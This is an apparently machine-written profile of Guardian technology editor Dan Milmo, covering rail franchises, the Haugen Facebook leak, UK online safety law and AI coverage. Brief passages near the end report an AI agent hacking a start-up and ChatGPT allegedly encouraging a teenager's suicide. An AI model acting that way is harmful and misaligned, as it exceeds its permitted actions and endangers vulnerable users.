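# Dan Milmo's career at the Guardian, from business reporting to global technology editor

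## Media, transport and industry reporting at the Guardian, 2000 to 2021

Dan Milmo is a British journalist and the global technology editor of the Guardian, which he joined in 2000. Before he moved to technology in September 2021, he covered media companies, transport and industry in a series of business journalism posts at the paper.

The Guardian is a British national newspaper that began in Manchester in 1821 and now has its main newsroom in London. Like other large papers, it has both specialist correspondents and desk editors. A correspondent writes stories on a beat, a subject area that the reporter covers regularly. Hibaq Farah's beat when she became a UK technology reporter, for instance, was artificial intelligence, big technology companies, social media platforms and the internet, according to Talking Biz News' *Farah becomes U.K. tech reporter at The Guardian*. A desk editor mostly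 decides what other people will cover and gets their copy ready to publish. Rosie Swash, as senior news editor, led coverage across the technology, environment, science and health desks, according to an announcement published by Roush (2026). Titles don't reliably show which job someone does, because British newspapers also call senior specialists "editor" when they spend most of their time reporting.

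### The posts on record

Milmo joined the Guardian in 2000 and has been industrial editor, media business editor and deputy business editor, among other roles, according to the speaker's note he wrote for London Tech Week, a technology conference where he appeared in June 2025. His profile on the Live Forever Club, a membership website with an archive of news articles, lists one more post and one more date.

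| Post | London Tech Week (Milmo's own note) | Live Forever Club (third-party profile) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport correspondent | not listed | listed, no dates |
| Media business editor | listed, no dates | listed, no dates |
| Deputy business editor | listed, no dates | listed as "Deputy Business & Consumer Editor", no dates |
| Industrial editor | listed, no dates | listed, no dates |
| Global technology editor | listed, no date; the page heading has "Technology Business Editor" | from September 2021 |

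The order of the earlier posts is unknown. Milmo put industrial editor first; the profile has it last, just before the move to technology. The September 2021 date and the title of transport correspondent both depend on the profile alone, which is weaker evidence than Milmo's own words. The transport post does at least fit the dated articles, since the three that reference lists record under Milmo's byline in these years are all about railways:

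- 27 September 2006: "Ex-GNER chief says high bids threaten franchises"
- 18 January 2009: "Rail firm plans £1 seat charge as crunch hits franchises"
- 3 May 2009: "National Express in talks over scrapping east coast franchise"

This account of Milmo's work is based on records of the articles (their headlines, dates and byline) and independent documents about the same events, not on the full articles.

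### The East Coast rail franchise

All three articles concern the main line from London to the north-east of England and Scotland, and how the government sold the right to run it.

From the mid-1990s, private companies ran Britain's passenger trains under franchises, contracts that the Department for Transport awarded by competition, typically for seven to ten years. The government subsidised operators on some routes. On busy routes like the East Coast, the operator could instead pay the government a premium, and bidders competed partly on its size. A company that forecast fast growth in passengers could promise a bigger premium, but it still owed the money if passenger numbers grew more slowly than forecast.

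Great North Eastern Railway (GNER), a subsidiary of the shipping and transport group Sea Containers, won the line again in 2005 by promising £1.3 billion over ten years. Critics thought at the time that it had bid too much. In September 2006, when Sea Containers was already in difficulty, Milmo reported a former GNER chief's warning about high bids. Sea Containers filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States the next month. By the end of the year the department had negotiated an end to the franchise and kept GNER running the trains under a management contract until it could find a successor.

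The successor was National Express, a transport group that already ran two other rail franchises. It took over in December 2007 and promised £1.4 billion over about seven and a half years. The fullest account of what happened next is *The InterCity East Coast Passenger Rail Franchise* (2011) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The report describes the £1.4 billion as the largest payment ever offered for a franchise, presumably counting only winning bids, since it also records that National Express had not made the highest offer in the competition. The department chose it from four final bidders on a balance of price and delivery plans.

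National Express stood to lose much less than it had promised to pay. The contract required it to lend up to £40 million to the subsidiary that ran the trains, to cover operating losses. If the subsidiary defaulted, National Express would owe the department £31 million plus whatever part of the £40 million it had not yet lent. That comes to £71 million at most, or about 5 per cent of the promised premium. The parent company did not have to put in more, although the department could, in some circumstances, take away its other franchises too.

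The recession then began, and the department raised concerns about the franchise as early as June 2008, about seven months into the contract. By January 2009 it considered the operator at high risk of failure. Milmo wrote about the plan to charge for seat reservations that same month. National Express went on to charge £2.50 for each leg of a journey, which passengers disliked. The charge did not rescue the operator's finances, and its income fell by 1 per cent in the first half of 2009, when the bid had counted on growth.

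In February 2009 National Express gave the department a set of proposed cost cuts and argued that it would also need major changes to the contract, including lower payments. The department refused because it was worried about the other operators. Five of the remaining fifteen franchises were also at high risk from falling revenue, and the National Audit Office calculated that softer terms for them could have cost the taxpayer between £200 million and £450 million.

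This was the dispute behind Milmo's article of 3 May. Nine days later, the Labour MP Jim Cousins (2009) put forward a House of Commons motion for other MPs to sign, *National Express East Coast Main Line Franchise*. It warned that terminating the franchise could leave a "billion pound plus hole" in the government's finances. No record connects the motion to the article, and talks between the company and the government were already public knowledge.

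Once it was clear that National Express would not continue, the two sides argued over the terms of its exit. The department asked for £200 million and the surrender of the company's two other franchises, neither of which was failing. It reasoned that a group should not be able to abandon a bad contract and keep profiting from good ones. National Express refused and offered a smaller sum, more than £100 million according to press reports, to give up the East Coast franchise alone. The department rejected that offer, again because of how other operators might respond. The auditors estimated that if those operators had sought exits on similar terms, they would have paid about £60 million in total and left taxpayers with losses of £140 million to £280 million.

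In July 2009 National Express announced that it would give the subsidiary no further support. According to the UK Parliament's *Statement on change of East Coast Main Line franchise* (2009), the transport secretary, Lord Adonis, waited until the stock market had closed before telling the company that its franchise would end at 11.59 pm on 13 November. A publicly owned company then took over the trains.

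It is still arguable who came out of the termination well. The National Audit Office judged in March 2011 that it had been value for money. National Express had paid £31 million on leaving, and setting up the state company and later returning the line to private hands would cost an estimated £15 million, leaving the taxpayer £16 million ahead on the termination itself. National Express also handed over, for nothing, assets that it had valued at £45 million. But the department could expect £330 million to £380 million less in premiums up to the end of 2012 than the contract required, a shortfall the auditors blamed on the recession and called unavoidable. That is far below the £1 billion Cousins had feared, but Cousins was counting payments due up to 2015.

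MPs were harsher four months later. *MPs slam DfT over East Coast rail franchise failure* (Johnstone, 2011) reported that the Public Accounts Committee, the Commons committee that examines government spending, put the possible loss at up to £410 million. The committee criticised the department for not checking whether the 2007 bids would survive an economic downturn. The auditors had found that omission reasonable, because forecasts at the time gave a very low probability of growth below 1 per cent by 2010 and because the contract protected the taxpayer if the operator defaulted.

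I would argue that the committee has the stronger case on how the department chose its operator, because by the auditors' own numbers the protection in the contract covered about a twentieth of the sum at stake. The auditors themselves recommended that bidders for future franchises should have to show how a severe downturn would affect their finances. The auditors' case for later terminating the contract rather than renegotiating it is strong, though it relies on an estimate of what other operators would have done.

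The warning in the 2006 headline still applied after National Express stopped running the line. A later private operator, Virgin Trains East Coast, had used up all £165 million of its parent companies' support by the end of January 2018, and the state took over again that June. Modern Railways' *Transport Committee report blames Stagecoach for franchise failure* reports that another Commons committee held the parent companies, Stagecoach and Virgin, mainly responsible, and also criticised how the department handled the bids.

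### Common ground with technology reporting

A reporter uses many of the same skills to cover railways and technology companies. This is an inference from the subject matter, as Milmo's conference note lists the posts but gives no reason for the move between them.

To follow the East Coast story, a reporter had to know the difference between a parent company and the subsidiary that held the contract, and how much money the parent had to give the subsidiary. The reporter also had to judge the intentions of a government department that was the customer, the supervisor and the other side in the negotiation. Adonis probably waited for the market to close because the news could move a share price. Large technology companies also have accounts, shareholders and regulators, and make commitments that look different when conditions change.

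Transport and industry reporters regularly cover mergers and labour disputes. Both also arise in technology, where competition authorities review takeovers and staff contest job cuts or working conditions. None of the three dated articles is about either subject, so the inference that covering them prepared Milmo for technology reporting rests on his job titles. The media business post may have been the closest preparation, because by the 2000s search engines and social networks were competing with newspapers and broadcasters for advertising.

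Milmo's experience of covering rail franchises was less useful for questions about what people see and say online, which came up immediately. He took the technology post in September 2021, the same month the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents that a former Facebook employee had leaked.

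## Global technology editor from 2021: Facebook, Frances Haugen and online safety

The former employee was Frances Haugen, an American data engineer who had worked at Google, Yelp and Pinterest before Facebook recruited her in 2019. The Wall Street Journal broke her story, mainly through its reporter Jeff Horwitz, and Milmo began reporting on Haugen when she made her name public in October.

### How Haugen got the documents out

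Haugen told the American television programme 60 Minutes that she had agreed to join Facebook only if her job involved fighting misinformation. She said a friend had come to believe online conspiracy theories and the friendship had ended (transcript in CBS News, *Whistleblower*). Facebook made her a product manager on Civic Integrity, a team of about 200 people that dealt with risks to elections, according to *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* (Morris, 2021). The company dissolved the team after the US election of November 2020, saying that other units had taken over the work. Haugen concluded that Facebook would no longer spend enough on safety.

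Horwitz had already approached Haugen, and she contacted him on the day the team ended. They described what followed at a conference two years later, in a conversation transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022). Haugen had read Horwitz's reporting on Facebook in India and trusted it. But by then she was working on counter-espionage, assumed that someone might be watching her devices, and sometimes went silent for long periods.

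Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico and then learned that Facebook employees could not live in a US territory, so she had about a month to move back or resign. Horwitz visited her there. She spent her last weeks searching Facebook's internal systems for anything that would help outsiders understand the company, including material unrelated to her job, such as an old slideshow that Instagram's leaders had made for the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Horwitz said the Journal's standards did not allow him to ask her for particular documents, though he admitted to pushing her. Both were surprised that Facebook didn't notice.

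Haugen left Facebook in May 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers then filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. A listed company must not mislead its shareholders, and they argued that Facebook had done so because its research contradicted its public statements. One of the lawyers, John Tye, told CBS News that under the Dodd-Frank Act no company can stop employees from sharing internal documents with the SEC. Giving the same documents to a newspaper was riskier, and Haugen has said she was prepared to go to prison.

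### What the Facebook Files contained

The Journal published the first of the Facebook Files on 13 September 2021. It described a programme called XCheck, which shielded celebrities, politicians and other prominent users from the normal enforcement of Facebook's rules and covered at least 5.8 million people in 2020. Four more articles followed that week, on Instagram and teenage girls, the ranking of posts, drug cartels and human traffickers, and vaccine misinformation. *The Facebook Papers* (Hendrix, 2021) lists Horwitz's name on all five.

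Haugen was still anonymous. Her lawyers warned her that Facebook would work out who she was as soon as reporters asked it for comment, and could then choose how to introduce her to the public. In August she decided to reveal her identity first. She appeared on 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 5 October.

One of Haugen's central claims was that Facebook had exaggerated its progress against hate speech. In a 2021 study, its own staff estimated that the company might be acting on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of the hate on Facebook and about 0.6 per cent of the violence and incitement, though they believed it was the best in the world at this work. Facebook responded, in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, that it had invested heavily in people and technology, and that if research had identified an exact solution, the industry and governments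 would have solved the problem long ago. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of doing nothing, but Facebook did not dispute the estimate in that response, and Haugen's complaint to the SEC was about what the company had told people, not how hard the problem is.

The figures on Instagram probably had the most influence on later policy. In one internal study, 13.5 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide worse, and 17 per cent said it made eating disorders worse. These are the girls' own judgements, so they can't show how much harm the app caused. Facebook published some of the research on 29 September and complained that press reports had mischaracterised its purpose and results. Its reply to 60 Minutes did not address the two percentages, but it included a statement from Instagram about pausing a planned version for younger children. In that statement,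 Instagram argued that children were already online and would be better off with something designed for them.

Haugen traced much of the trouble to Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking formula, which picks the posts that each user sees. The new formula favoured posts that drew comments, shares and reactions, and at one time an angry-face reaction counted five times as much as a like. She argued that a user who scrolls for five minutes sees perhaps 100 posts out of thousands, and that the formula picks the ones most likely to get a response. Anger is the easiest response to provoke, in her view, so a safer formula would mean that users spent less time on the site and Facebook earned less from advertising. She also had some evidence from outside the company in a 2019 internal report, which recorded complaints from European political parties that the change had pushed them towards negative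 messages and more extreme positions.

Facebook replied that the purpose was to favour conversations between friends and family. It also pointed out that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before social media, and was falling in some countries where internet use had risen. This is a fairly good reply to the claim that Facebook caused polarisation, but a weaker one to the parties' complaint, because they were describing how they had changed their own campaigning. Facebook had cut the value of the angry reaction to zero by September 2019.

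Facebook also questioned Haugen's standing. After the Senate hearing, its spokeswoman Lena Pietsch said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports, had never attended a meeting with top executives, and had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question (Fortune, 2021). These points are a reason for caution about Haugen's reading of the company's motives, but they matter much less for the documents, because Facebook's own researchers wrote them.

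### Milmo's articles and the Facebook Papers

Milmo had been in the technology post for about a month at most when Haugen went public. Reference lists record three articles under Milmo's byline on 4 and 5 October:

- 4 October 2021, with Kari Paul: "Facebook putting profit before public good, says whistleblower Frances Haugen"
- 4 October 2021: "How losing a friend to misinformation drove Facebook whistleblower"
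- 5 October 2021: "Facebook whistleblower accuses firm of serially misleading over safety"

The second is a profile, and its headline refers to the story Haugen told on 60 Minutes about the friend. The third is about her complaints to the SEC. Milmo also wrote about Haugen for the 15 October issue of the Guardian Weekly, the paper's international magazine, and later interviewed her. The interview is probably "I never wanted to be a whistleblower. But lives were in danger", which is listed under 23 October in *Facebook Doc Stories*, a running list of coverage kept by Harbath (2021), but the list gives no bylines.

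By then Haugen's team had shared the documents with many more newsrooms, which the Columbia Journalism Review described as a hand-picked group of outlets. They received redacted versions of what Haugen had given the SEC, without the names of users and junior employees, and agreed to hold their stories until Monday 25 October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?* (2021), the delay gave reporters time to analyse the material and Facebook time to answer questions. Several outlets published early, on 22 October.

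The Guardian does not seem to have been one of them. Hendrix's list of 19 outlets publishing from the documents in late October includes the Financial Times, Reuters, Le Monde and Süddeutsche Zeitung, but not the Guardian. The total fits the Los Angeles Times count of 17 American organisations and a separate European group, if the French and German papers are the European group. The group expanded afterwards, and Harbath remarked on how hard it was to keep up, so the Guardian could have joined then. Harbath's list has three Guardian articles from 22 and 23 October, but it also includes a Telegraph opinion piece by a Facebook executive, so being on it isn't good evidence of access to the documents.

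On the available record, Milmo's role was fairly narrow. He reported on Haugen early and often, and spoke to her, but Horwitz and the Journal obtained the documents and established what was in them.

### Encryption and news in the Online Safety Act

On 25 October, the day the embargo ended, Haugen gave evidence in London to the parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill. The bill became the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The act makes online platforms responsible for certain harmful content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Two of the stories that headline indexes credit to Milmo are about disputes that continued throughout the bill's passage.

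In November 2021 Milmo reported that Meta, Facebook's newly renamed parent company, was delaying default end-to-end encryption on Messenger and Instagram until 2023. This encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it only on the recipient's, so the company carrying it can't read it. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, already worked this way. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, said the company wanted to take its time and get the change right.

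Child-safety groups welcomed the delay. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that Meta should not go ahead until it could show that children would be at no greater risk. The concern was partly technical, because platforms find known abuse images by comparing the files people send with digital fingerprints of images already identified. A company can't do that on its servers if it can't see the files. Meta's services were the largest source of reports of such images to the American clearing house that collects them.

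Privacy groups such as the Open Rights Group replied that nobody can weaken encryption for criminals alone. A tool that scans messages for abuse images runs on everyone's phone, including those of journalists, their sources and people hiding from violent partners. A government could also later tell the company to scan for something else. Davis took a position between the two, in which Meta would keep encryption intact and look for abusers through account details, suspicious behaviour and reports from users. Those methods can catch an adult who contacts many children. They are much less likely to find two adults quietly exchanging images, and the charities' argument is hardest to answer in those cases.

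Parliament left the dispute over encrypted messaging partly unresolved. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. In September 2023, however, the government told the House of Lords that Ofcom could do so only where technically feasible, so both sides could claim a partial win. Meta began switching on default encryption in Messenger that December.

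Milmo's July 2022 story covered a change to protect news. Publishers feared that platforms facing large fines would remove too much, and that automated systems would take down legitimate journalism. The government responded with what is now section 18 of the Act, which applies to the largest platforms. Before removing or restricting a recognised news publisher's content, a platform must notify the publisher, give its reasons and allow reasonable time for a reply. It may act first if the content would amount to a criminal offence under the Act or expose the platform to legal liability.

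The argument for the rule is that news loses most of its value within hours, so a successful appeal a week later does little good. But the rule also leaves false or harmful articles online during those hours, so much depends on who counts as a news publisher. The Act's tests include having editorial control, a standards code and a complaints procedure, which a determined propagandist could set up. The Guardian almost certainly qualifies, so Milmo was covering a rule that would benefit his own paper, as any technology reporter at a British newspaper would have been.

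### The ban on social media for under-16s

On 15 June 2026 the British government, then under Keir Starmer, announced that it would ban social media platforms from serving children under 16. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) gives Australia's ban as the model. The announcement also included limits on livestreaming and contact from strangers, and a minimum age of 18 for AI "romantic companion" chatbots.

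The government relied heavily on a consultation that ran from March to May and drew more than 116,000 responses. Nine in ten parents supported a ban, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. Because respondents chose to take part, these figures are weaker evidence of national opinion than a properly sampled poll. Just before the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *UK under-16 social media ban* that some child-safety charities that had campaigned for action warned a blanket ban could backfire.

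By December Andy Burnham was prime minister and the plan was much more specific. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) sets out the test for whether the ban covers a platform. Users must be able to view content from other users, and the platform must have at least one of the following:

- an infinite feed
- persuasive features, such as visible likes, stories that disappear or recommendation algorithms, together with a prominent way to interact with other users

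The government expects this to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Ofcom will be able to fine companies the greater of £18 million and 10 per cent of their qualifying worldwide revenue.

This test is closer to Haugen's kind of argument than to the older debate about removing bad posts, because it depends on how a platform holds attention rather than on what any particular post contains. But Haugen wanted Facebook to change its ranking for everyone, while the ban takes children off the platforms and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged for those who remain. She also told Horwitz in 2022 that the main point of her disclosures was never teenage mental health but people dying in countries where Facebook is effectively the internet, which a British age limit does not address.

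The government also does not intend the ban to cover messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), so the dispute over encrypted messages continues separately.

The ban's success depends first on age checks. Many adults will not need a new check, because they have held an account for more than 16 years or have linked a credit card to it. Others may have to let software estimate their age from their face. Critics cite Australian research showing that age verification is difficult to enforce, according to ABC News' *Britain will ban children under 16 from social media platforms from May* (2026). YouTube and Meta have warned that a blanket restriction could push children into unregulated spaces. Both companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but the charities, which have no such interest, had expressed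 a similar worry.

Opposition parties mostly object to the details. Laura Trott, for the Conservatives, called the plan a welcome step but said that naming platforms was not enough without tackling addictive design. Anna Sabine, for the Liberal Democrats, said it was "riddled with loopholes" because children could scroll without an account and platforms could recategorise themselves to escape the ban. Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, confirms that the ban would not cover a platform that dropped the features that trigger it. That looks more like the policy succeeding than a loophole, provided the platform does remove them. Sabine's point about scrolling without an account is stronger. The government has promised rules against it but has committed only to putting them before Parliament by May 2027, so they may not be in force when the ban begins.

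The government scheduled the main regulations for Parliament on 8 December 2026, and MPs and peers still have to debate and vote on them. If they approve them, the ban will start on 26 May 2027, and Ofcom will publish the final list of platforms that month.

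## How artificial intelligence became central to Milmo's work, 2023 to 2026

Milmo had been global technology editor for a little over a year when OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers users' questions using a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months, and by spring 2023 some of the people building such systems were publicly warning about them.

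In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics, some of them at Human Rights Watch, replied that scientists should deal with the harms they already knew about. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, shared the statement online, and in June news broke that Britain would host an international summit on AI.

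### The Bletchley summit

Governments, companies and researchers met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is mostly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories warned that these models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed bias, privacy and fairness as problems to address. In the declaration, which was not binding, the countries resolved to cooperate, encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans and agreed to meet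 again in 2024.

A smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and the main Western AI companies met on the second day, without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of the testing.

Six days later, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on tests before releasing their next models (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The published statement is vaguer. The governments mostly promised to make plans, and no company promised to hold back a model that did badly.

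Milmo covered the summit with his Guardian colleague Kiran Stacey. Reference lists record two articles under their joint byline on 1 November. "UK, US, EU and China sign declaration of AI's 'catastrophic' danger" is a slightly stronger headline than the declaration supports, since the countries wrote only of a potential for catastrophic harm. The other article rounds up what people said at the summit, and its headline begins with Elon Musk's view of AI, "It's not clear we can control it".

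The following week, a newsletter by Milmo ran under a headline calling the summit a success. Editors often write headlines, so this is weak evidence of Milmo's view, but it is the closest thing on record to an opinion from Milmo about AI policy.

### Whether the summit was a success

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, broadly agreed with that headline. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he conceded that both agreements were thin on detail, and called Sunak's decision to interview Musk in public "silly". But nobody had held such a conversation when engineers were building the internet, and Martin thought cyber-attacks were still a consequence. He also approved of inviting China, because rules without China's signature would not be global. He was comparing the summit with no summit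 at all, which is an easy standard to meet. Martin defended the comparison by arguing that Britain had not beaten other countries to hosting one, so no better summit was available.

Meyer (2023) reached a similar verdict in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, written for the American business magazine Fortune.

On 30 October, before the summit began, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International and trade union confederations from Britain, Europe and the United States (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). They complained that the agenda was about remote, speculative dangers, when people were already losing jobs because of algorithms or being unfairly profiled when they applied for loans. They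 also objected that the government had invited the companies that build AI and marginalised the workers and communities most affected by it.

The first complaint was only partly right. One of the eight roundtables on the opening day was about harm to society, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records its members discussing threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. Members of the roundtable on loss of control were less alarmed than the letter might suggest. They agreed that current models posed no existential risk, though they couldn't rule one out for later models. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak's defence was that people did not need to lose sleep over such risks yet, but that the consequences would be very serious if they came about.

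The complaint about the guest list was stronger, and some guests shared it. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, said that later summits needed more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. She compared the companies she heard describing their safety policies in the closed sessions to "school kids marking their own homework", and concluded that governments had to regulate as fast as they could.

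Martin and the letter's signatories were also closer on priorities than their conclusions suggest. Martin recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data on a huge scale. He worried that talk of extinction could similarly divert effort from present dangers.

The summit's diplomacy can fairly be called a "success". Clifford told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda, and governments have since held further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. But the summit produced no rules for AI companies, so it wasn't a success in regulating them.

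### From Bletchley to London Tech Week

The countries at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of AI, to be led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It came out on 29 January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, and Milmo wrote an explainer the same day on its findings about jobs, climate and cyberwar.

A week later Milmo previewed the Paris summit on the Guardian's science podcast, in the episode *DeepSeek, weapons and climate?* (2025). Alex Hern, then the paper's UK technology editor, had been the podcast's guest for the Seoul summit, in *Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson* (2024). Hern has since become an AI writer at The Economist, according to SXSW London's *Alex Hern*. His departure may have left more of the subject to Milmo, but two podcast episodes are not enough to show it.

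On 10 June 2025 Milmo moderated a panel on the main stage of London Tech Week. The speakers were Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Clifford, by then the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. The subject was a long way from Bletchley. The agenda, London Tech Week's *How AI Can Tackle the World's Biggest Challenges* (2025), has four groups of questions:

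- how to unlock AI's potential in healthcare, education and reversing climate change
- how far AI could improve life around the world, given the barriers
- how companies, governments and research bodies should work together
- how to make sure the data is good enough

Catastrophic risk is not among them. The optimism comes from the conference programme, and Milmo's job as moderator was to question other people, so the panel is not evidence of his own view of AI.

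Milmo's speaker's note for the conference, a short description of his job, contains no opinion on AI either. According to the note, as global technology editor he had covered topics "from the rise of generative AI to all things Elon Musk-related". Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or other material. London Tech Week headed the note "Technology Business Editor", but the panel listing has "Global Technology Editor". The listing is almost certainly right, because Milmo uses that title in the note.

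### How much of the work is about AI

The best available measure is *Dan Milmo*, a page in an online directory of journalists that lists 22 Guardian articles from June and July 2026. In the table, an article counts as mainly about AI if its headline names AI or an AI company. A second row adds articles whose headlines name neither but whose summaries give AI as the main cause or purpose of the events.

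| Subject | June | July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or an AI company in the headline | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| AI central to the summary only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Age limits for social media | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Other regulation of technology companies | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cyber-attacks | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All articles | 12 | 10 | 22 |

AI therefore accounts for seven of the 22 articles (32 per cent) on the strict rule and nine (41 per cent) on the looser one. The two extra articles cover the carbon emissions of data centres and SpaceX overtaking Amazon in market value. The SpaceX article is the more doubtful inclusion, since it involves AI only through the company's purchase of Cursor, an AI coding start-up.

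The list is incomplete, and software wrote its summaries. It seems to run from newest to oldest, and its oldest entries are about the British government's announcement of a social media ban for under-16s, so it probably starts in mid-June, when that story was at its height. Excluding the articles on age limits, nine of the remaining 16 are about AI. The list doesn't show which articles Milmo wrote with colleagues, and because it covers only two months, it can't show how fast AI's share of his work has grown since 2023.

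A second list, Bridgehead Communications' *Dan Milmo*, tracks coverage of health and social care and has a similar proportion. Three of its nine articles from September 2025 to September 2026 have AI in the headline. The latest, from 29 September 2026, is about a study of screen time and children's learning. The page still describes Milmo as the Guardian's global technology editor.

Some of the articles are about the AI companies. In June 2026 Milmo reported that OpenAI had staggered the release of a model at the Trump administration's request, and that Meta had paused a tool that tracked employees in order to train AI. In July he covered OpenAI's disclosure that one of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked a start-up.

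### Chatbots and mental health

By 2025 many people were talking to chatbots about their feelings, and some families said the conversations had done serious harm. That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

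On 8 September Milmo published an article whose headline cited an expert's view that chatbots' effect on mental health was a warning about where AI was heading. The expert was probably Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Bridgehead Communications lists Soares among the people quoted in Milmo's articles but does not say which article quoted him. That month Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

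Soares and Yudkowsky argue that developers train a model until it scores well rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can pick up tendencies nobody chose. They see a chatbot that feeds a vulnerable person's delusions as an early, small case of a failure that could be fatal in a far more capable system. Someone can accept that the present harm is real and still doubt the prediction, because companies can study and correct a fault in a product that millions of people use. Soares answers that there may be no second attempt with a powerful enough system. The headline attributes the warning to the expert, so it should not count as Milmo's opinion.

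In December 2025 Milmo reported research finding that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support. The figure matches a survey that month by the AI Security Institute, which Britain had launched at Bletchley under an earlier name. In that survey, a third of respondents had done so in the past year, and fewer than one in ten did so every week.

### AI-made images of child abuse

Two of the July 2026 headlines are about warnings to parents who post pictures of their children online. The danger comes from "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image. Making such an image of a child was already a crime in Britain, because the law covers realistic fakes as well as photographs.

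The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material and works to remove it, identified 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Platforms rely on fingerprint matching, which misses newly made images. Investigators also have to work out whether the child in a picture is real and needs rescuing.

Advice to parents can reduce the supply of photographs, but it does nothing about the apps and leaves families to deal with a danger that the apps' makers created.

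### Data centres and their emissions

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need constant power and cooling. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

One of Milmo's July headlines put big technology companies' carbon emissions at a third of France's. France emits roughly 370 million tonnes a year, so the companies' total would be about 120 million. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but companies and countries count emissions differently. A company's total usually includes its suppliers' emissions, such as those from making the steel and cement for a new building, while a country's official total covers only its own territory. Companies can also lower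 their reported emissions by buying certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere, even if the grid that supplies the data centre burns gas.

Another headline from the same month, "Stymied datacentre projects threaten global AI revolution", is about developers failing to build fast enough. Every cancelled project slows AI down but also avoids some emissions. Any claim that AI could help reverse climate change, like the one in the London Tech Week agenda, has to count datacentre emissions against the benefit.

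### Copyright and the Anthropic settlement

In July 2026 Milmo reported that Bloomsbury, the publisher of Harry Potter, would receive millions from a copyright settlement with Anthropic. The case began in 2024, when Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books to train its models, and had also downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries.

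In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, because the model turned them into something new instead of replacing them. But he ruled that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and that Anthropic would face a trial over damages.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 before legal fees for each of about 480,000 books. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages could in theory have exceeded $70 billion, which gave the company a strong reason not to risk a trial.

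Despite its size, the settlement covered only how Anthropic had obtained the books. The judge's ruling in favour of training still stood, although it does not bind other courts. The summary in the journalist directory omits this distinction and describes the claimants only as authors whose works Anthropic had used to train its models.
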